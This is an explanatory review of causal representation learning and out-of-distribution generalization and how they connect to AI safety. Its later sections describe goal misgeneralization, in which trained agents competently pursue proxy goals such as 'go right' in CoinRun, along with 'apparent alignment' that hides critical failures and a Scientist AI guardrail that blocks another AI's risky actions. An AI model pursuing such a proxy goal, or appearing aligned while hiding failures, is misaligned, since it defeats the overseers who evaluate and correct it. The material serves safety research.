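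The proof has two steps. The first shows that the encoder's outputs are linear functions of the true variables, plus a constant. With one hidden variable z and polynomials of degree two, for example, both ẑ and ẑ² must be polynomials in z of degree at most two, because the learned decoder reproduces the same observations as g. If ẑ had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must have degree one. The second step shows that ẑₖ, a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant, depends only on zᵢ. Under the intervention, ẑₖ and zᵢ are both constant while the other variables still vary in every direction. Any nonzero weight on the others would make ẑₖ vary, so those weights are zero.

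One such intervention on each variable is enough to identify all of them, up to order, shift and scale. The theorem is unusually general because it assumes nothing about the causal arrows between the variables or the shape of their distribution. It identifies only the variables, so the arrows have to be worked out separately.

The assumption about g is more restrictive. If g is a polynomial of degree ten in four hidden variables, such as the coordinates of two balls in a picture, the condition on its coefficients requires at least 1,001 pixel values, unless most coefficients are zero. Camera images are also not generally polynomial functions of object positions. For other smooth, reversible maps, Ahuja and colleagues prove only that the variables can be recovered approximately, and only with many interventions that fix the same variable at different values. Their experiments with rendered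 images of balls also suggest that one intervention per variable is too few for such maps.

### A test on a real optical system

Most methods of this kind have been tried mainly on synthetic data that fit their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a "light tunnel", a physical device in which colored light passes through two rotating polarizers to a camera. Five settings determine the image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. The experimenters control all five, so they know the true values a method should recover. A network trained with these values as labels could predict them from new images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

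Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families and, as a control, also ran each on noiseless simulated data. The first, a contrastive method by Buchholz and colleagues (Schölkopf among them), learns from interventions on each variable. On 60,000 simulated images, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings, where 1 is perfect. On real images the correlation was only 0.29, and five runs produced five very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, because the method assumes that the same settings always give the same image.

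The second method compares several kinds of measurement of the same scene. It recovered the colors but not the polarizer angles, even when one measurement was an almost direct reading of the angle. The third, CITRIS, learns from sequences and is told which variable was changed at each step. It had done well on several visually complex synthetic data sets, but here it failed on both real and simulated data, so noise can't be the main explanation. The team left out a step that CITRIS's developers used to select the best model, because it requires knowing the true variables.

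The test did not include the method of Ahuja and colleagues, but their exact theorem makes the same no-noise assumption as the contrastive method. The tunnel also tests only the theory's step from variables to images, because the experimenters choose the settings, which makes the causal relations among them artificial. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a lead author of the 2021 paper, and his colleagues, Gamella's team clarified what it had written about that step and corrected a statement about one metric. The revised paper still reports the failures.

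In the same tunnel, finding causes among variables given as sensor readings seems easier than learning the variables from pixels. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) searched for the causes of a light reading using up to 20 environments, and one of its methods consistently selected them more accurately than competing methods.

### Why not train one huge model on everything?

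Schölkopf and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a large enough network, trained on enough environments and interventions, might generalize across them without any explicit causal machinery. They concede that bigger models and data sets can often beat OOD benchmarks in the short term. They also describe some standard practice in causal terms, such as shifting a training image by a few pixels, which they treat as an artificial intervention that leaves the label unchanged.

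Advocates of the causal approach reply that nobody can test in advance whether the training data are diverse enough, and if they aren't, the error under a new shift can be arbitrarily large. BioCLIP 2's uneven accuracy across camera traps is consistent with this concern, and Colored MNIST showed that even diverse data may not help ordinary training if the informative cases are rare. Advocates also argue that every model relies on assumptions to generalize, and that the causal approach makes them explicit. When those assumptions hold, a learner that ignores them should do worse. They also argue that knowledge divided into separate mechanisms should be easier to reuse in an environment that is similar but not identical.

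The point about diversity applies to causal methods too, since they also rely on untested assumptions about future shifts. The second point holds only if those assumptions are true. A large network might also learn separable mechanisms on its own if its training rewards this.

### What robust agents must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) addresses this last possibility with a proof. The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score, or utility. The environment can shift through local interventions, which set a variable to a constant or change its value in a way that doesn't depend on other variables, and through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable expected score. If the agent has zero regret under every such shift, its decisions are enough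 to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the score. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether Y is 0 or 1. With probability q the environment stays unchanged, and otherwise an intervention sets Y to 0. The best guess is 1 only when q × P(Y = 1) exceeds one half, so if the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, P(Y = 1) must be 0.8. If the switching point moves when this is repeated with another variable, X, fixed at different values, then X influences Y.

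The theorem holds for all but finely tuned environments. It assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not affect the environment, so it covers classification but not a robot whose actions change what happens next. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents that pursue goals over several steps, and finds that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to learn how the environment responds to its actions.

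Both sides of the debate can use this result. It supports the claim that strong robustness requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't specify how an agent must acquire that knowledge, so a huge network could acquire it through ordinary training. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that training across many domains gives agents an incentive to learn causal models.

The standard of robustness is also very demanding. In Arjovsky's three-variable example, the safe rule "predict X₁" has an expected squared error of 1 for every β. But when β is 10, the best rule also uses X₂ and has an error of about 0.01. The safe rule has high regret there, so the theorem does not apply to it. Someone who needs only tolerable performance under a few shifts may need much less than a full causal model.

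### Do causal features help on real data?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied this question on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics. The data were tables with named variables, so the variables did not have to be learned from raw data such as pixels. They used existing research to decide which variables cause each outcome. For diabetes, for example, they classed 4 of 25 variables as clearly causal, including education and former smoking, and 6 as effects, including high blood pressure. They then trained models on different sets of variables in some domains and tested them in others.

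In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models that used only clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding variables that were effects of the outcome improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. REx and IRM, which the team could run on eight tasks, never beat standard models trained on a broader set of "arguably causal" variables.

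Nastl and Hardt say that this doesn't contradict the theory, because these data probably don't meet its assumptions. The causal rule is the best protection against arbitrarily large shifts, but the real shifts may have been mild. In Arjovsky's example, ERM trained with β at 10 and 20 has a lower error than the causal rule even beyond that range, for any β between about 4 and 30.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reexamined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the variables labeled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many of the other variables had a stable relation to it. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were interfering. In a simulation, the causal predictor predicted better when the non-causal relations reversed at test time, and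 the model with all variables predicted better when nothing changed. Machlanski and colleagues chose the reversal themselves, so the simulation shows when causal features should help, but not how often they do. They also concede that data sets rarely include all the causes of an outcome. In practice, careful researchers picked these variables from the best available knowledge and still did not get stable predictors.

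Broad training can also produce causal skills directly. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic causal systems. The model performed well at inferring the causal graph of the real light tunnel and at telling cause from effect in 95 pairs of real variables from several sciences. This is some evidence for the huge-model view, although the synthetic training data had causal structure built in and the model was given measured variables rather than images.

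## What does this research have to do with AI safety?

The two main papers both argue for reliability. Neither is about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their users intend. The link to alignment comes mostly from Krueger's thesis and later work.

### Reliable predictions and credit scores

The main text of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* presents distribution shift as a major obstacle to using neural networks in practice. It comes closest to a social concern in a short passage on fairness. Some researchers call a model fair if its risk is the same for different groups, such as men and women. The V-REx penalty resembles a measure of how far a model falls short of this standard, but Krueger and colleagues seek equal risk to improve generalization rather than as a goal in itself.

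Schölkopf and colleagues focus more on decisions. They argue that people who rely on an algorithm need to trust that its predictions will stay valid when conditions change, so OOD generalization shouldn't be reduced to accuracy on a test set.

Sometimes conditions change because people react to the algorithm. Suppose a lender scores applicants by their current debt and their address. Applicants can raise their scores by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay the next loan, or by moving to a richer neighborhood, which probably doesn't. In an invented example, 90% of 1,000 borrowers in the richer neighborhood repay. If 500 people move there and still repay at their old rate of 70%, the neighborhood's rate falls to 83%, but the model still predicts 90%. A score that uses only causes of repayment would be harder to game, but it might be less accurate. Nastl and Hardt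 found that models restricted to causes predicted worse even in new domains, although they did not study people trying to game a score.

### Krueger's alignment argument

In his 2021 thesis, Krueger discusses REx in the context of AI alignment. He warns that without progress in alignment, advanced AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human survival. He also argues that a high benchmark score is often good evidence of what a system can do, but not of whether it is aligned.

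Krueger first distinguishes generalizing well from generalizing as a human would. A system needs some shared understanding of the world to interpret what people tell it. For instance, it should take "Make me a sandwich" as a request for food, not a request to be turned into a sandwich. But adversarial examples show that image classifiers can match human accuracy on ordinary pictures and still rely on features that people don't notice. Krueger cites evidence that these features are real patterns in the data. If so, the classifier may be generalizing differently from people rather than badly.

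He distinguishes systems by the concepts they learn. Sub-human concepts miss the underlying structure of the data. In tests by Schott and colleagues, for example, a wide range of deep learning methods could not reliably predict basic properties of unfamiliar images, even though the training images were labeled with those properties. Super-human concepts would be better than ours, and possibly unintelligible to us.

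Super-human concepts are welcome for capability but worrying for alignment, because people could not check the reasoning behind a decision. They might have to decide whether to trust a system's recommendation when they cannot understand the reasons for it. The system might also conclude that the concepts people use to describe their values are incoherent, which could leave even a well-intentioned system dangerously confused. Krueger considers super-human concepts more dangerous than sub-human ones, because a system that has them could outsmart people. He would prefer AI systems to use human concepts at least until there is good reason to believe that the super-human ones are aligned.

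Krueger then argues that behavior in unfamiliar situations is a useful source of evidence about whether a system is aligned. Many different models can get the same score on data from the training distribution and behave differently elsewhere. Someone interested only in capability might accept any of them, but users often have preferences about new situations that the training objective does not express. A system may even have learned a proxy goal that matches the intended goal during training but diverges from it later.

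This supports testing models out of distribution more directly than it supports training them with REx. A feature that people wouldn't recognize can still predict equally well in every environment, so an invariant model could use concepts unlike ours.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of proxy goal. Krueger, by then at the University of Cambridge, joined the project after its first preprint. The team trained agents to play games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and then changed one aspect of each game.

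| Game | Training | Test | Behavior at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with lines | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
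| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents remained competent. In CoinRun, after 200 million steps of training on 100,000 generated levels, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles while heading to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from capability failure, in which an agent no longer does anything sensible. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

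Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One averages the probability of τ over many possible goals, and the other averages it over simple rules that react to what is in front of the agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

p(τ | some goal) > p(τ | some simple rule)

In a small grid world, the team constructed paths to the goal's former location and calculated a 0.9999 probability that they came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the games the team inferred the goal from behavior.

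In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" could both explain the agent's behavior. To test which was correct, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned a different proxy from the part that estimates reward.

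Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Colored MNIST needed a much larger share, 13%, probably because ignoring color lowers a classifier's training accuracy, whereas an agent that seeks the coin loses nothing in the other levels. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In their version, training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

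Another approach lets the agent keep learning after the change. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline got the coin 55.5% of the time, and an agent trained in the standard way did only 3.6 points better. A different algorithm, ACE, generalized to the intended goal after further learning in the changed levels, where it received no reward information. This approach helps only if the agent can safely spend time in the new situation first.

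Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors, including REx, might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. REx would not have helped prevent the failure with the original CoinRun training levels, because the coin is at the right end in all of them. However someone divides these levels into environments, going right and seeking the coin earn the same reward in each. REx would need an environment in which the coin had moved, and ordinary training already does much better once it includes some levels like that.

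REx also addresses prediction rather than goals. One could apply it to predicting reward, but the permeable wall example shows why that might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that even an agent with correct reward estimates could learn to act on a different goal.

### Capability and caution

Better generalization also makes AI systems more capable, so research on it could speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to control. Krueger accepts that alignment techniques can help a system perform more tasks competently without ensuring that it performs them safely. He describes a stage of "apparent alignment," in which a system works well enough to look useful but has critical failures that nobody has detected, perhaps because they are rare or slow to appear. REx could conceivably push a system into this stage by removing its more obvious errors.

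Krueger answers that a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is sufficiently aligned or only appears to be would help prevent premature deployment. OOD tests could help make this distinction if the testers think of the right situations. He also favors developing safety techniques faster than dangerous capabilities, but admits that it can be hard to estimate which of the two a project will advance more.

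A less ambitious aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs and fall back on a safe default, such as asking a person. Krueger finds this appealing because users are often content with a system that merely avoids catastrophe. He also argues that it should be easier, since a system needs only one bit of information to report whether it knows what to do, but may need many to describe the right action. A simple rule can also mark a whole region of inputs as unsafe, even if the right behavior differs in every part of that region.

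But detection may have to be almost perfect. Krueger imagines an AI system that decides whether code is safe to run, and a single wrong approval could be catastrophic. Detection could also be hard. In CoinRun, the test levels contained the same kinds of objects as the training levels and only the coin's position was new, so a detector would have had to recognize that this particular change mattered.

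### Scientist AI

Bengio's more recent safety proposal centers on uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, uses CoinRun to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. It proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, that would answer questions without having goals of its own. This part of the plan builds on a later account of agency by Krueger. On this account, most risks of losing control require an AI system to have intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of them should prevent most of those risks.

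Scientist AI would have two components. A world model would propose causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Each theory would be a causal model whose variables would be statements about the world in ordinary or formal language, rather than quantities discovered in pixels.

The system would weight each theory as follows:

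weight of theory ∝ P(data | theory) × prior

A theory's prior probability shrinks exponentially with its length. If it halves with each extra bit, a theory three bits longer than another that fits the data equally well gets an eighth of the weight. The inference machine would approximate the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Ordinary training may instead settle on a single explanation even if others fit just as well.

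In CoinRun, "the coin gives the reward" and "the end of the level gives the reward" fit the original training data equally well. A system of this kind should keep both theories, whereas REx looks for a single invariant relation. The system should then be uncertain once the coin is no longer at the end, although its preference for short theories could still favor the wrong one. Bengio and his co-authors want to use such uncertainty in a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

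The plan addresses distribution shift by generating synthetic examples from the world model, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. These examples can be only as good as the theories behind them. The approach has worked best where the world model is known, as in Go, and has generally been less successful where the model has to be learned. Researchers have used generative flow networks, a technique the plan could build on, to sample causal models in proportion to their probability, but only for short theories in specific domains. By the paper's own account, nobody has yet shown that these methods scale.

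### Causal claims about what happens inside a model

Causal representation learning continues more directly in interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from causal representation learning to language models. As in 2021, the team includes researchers from Mila and the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Mila lists a version as accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

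They distinguish three kinds of claims, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association:** a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, predict whether it will refuse. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that the model uses it.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the tested prompts, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model.
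- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt on which the model complied, a specific change to its activations would have made it refuse.

Safety checks often depend on counterfactuals. For example, knowing whether a safeguard prevented harm requires knowing what the model would have produced without it. Joshi and colleagues say that guarantees about counterfactuals are exceptionally difficult to obtain because they require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed in the hypothetical case.

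In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the team found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The team judged each claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes," which may be conventional in the field. The study is therefore better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

Identifiability is also a problem for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several different sets can do this about equally well, so a good score does not show that a feature corresponds to a real concept. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It can provably recover a concept such as sentiment, but not if sentiment and topic always change together. The standard scores for checking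 such a recovery can also produce systematic false positives and false negatives when their assumptions fail, according to another 2026 paper on Mila's page for Patrik Reizinger, Joshi's co-author.

Nanda and colleagues argue, more pragmatically, that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks related to their ultimate goal and judge methods by their success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it carries over to other situations. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found in 2025 that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features fail under distribution shift. That result supports testing interpretability methods on unfamiliar data, which a pragmatist could do without any causal theory. The theory would be more useful if it could predict the failures. Joshi and colleagues propose studying whether it can predict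 which prompts an edit will work on before anyone edits the model.
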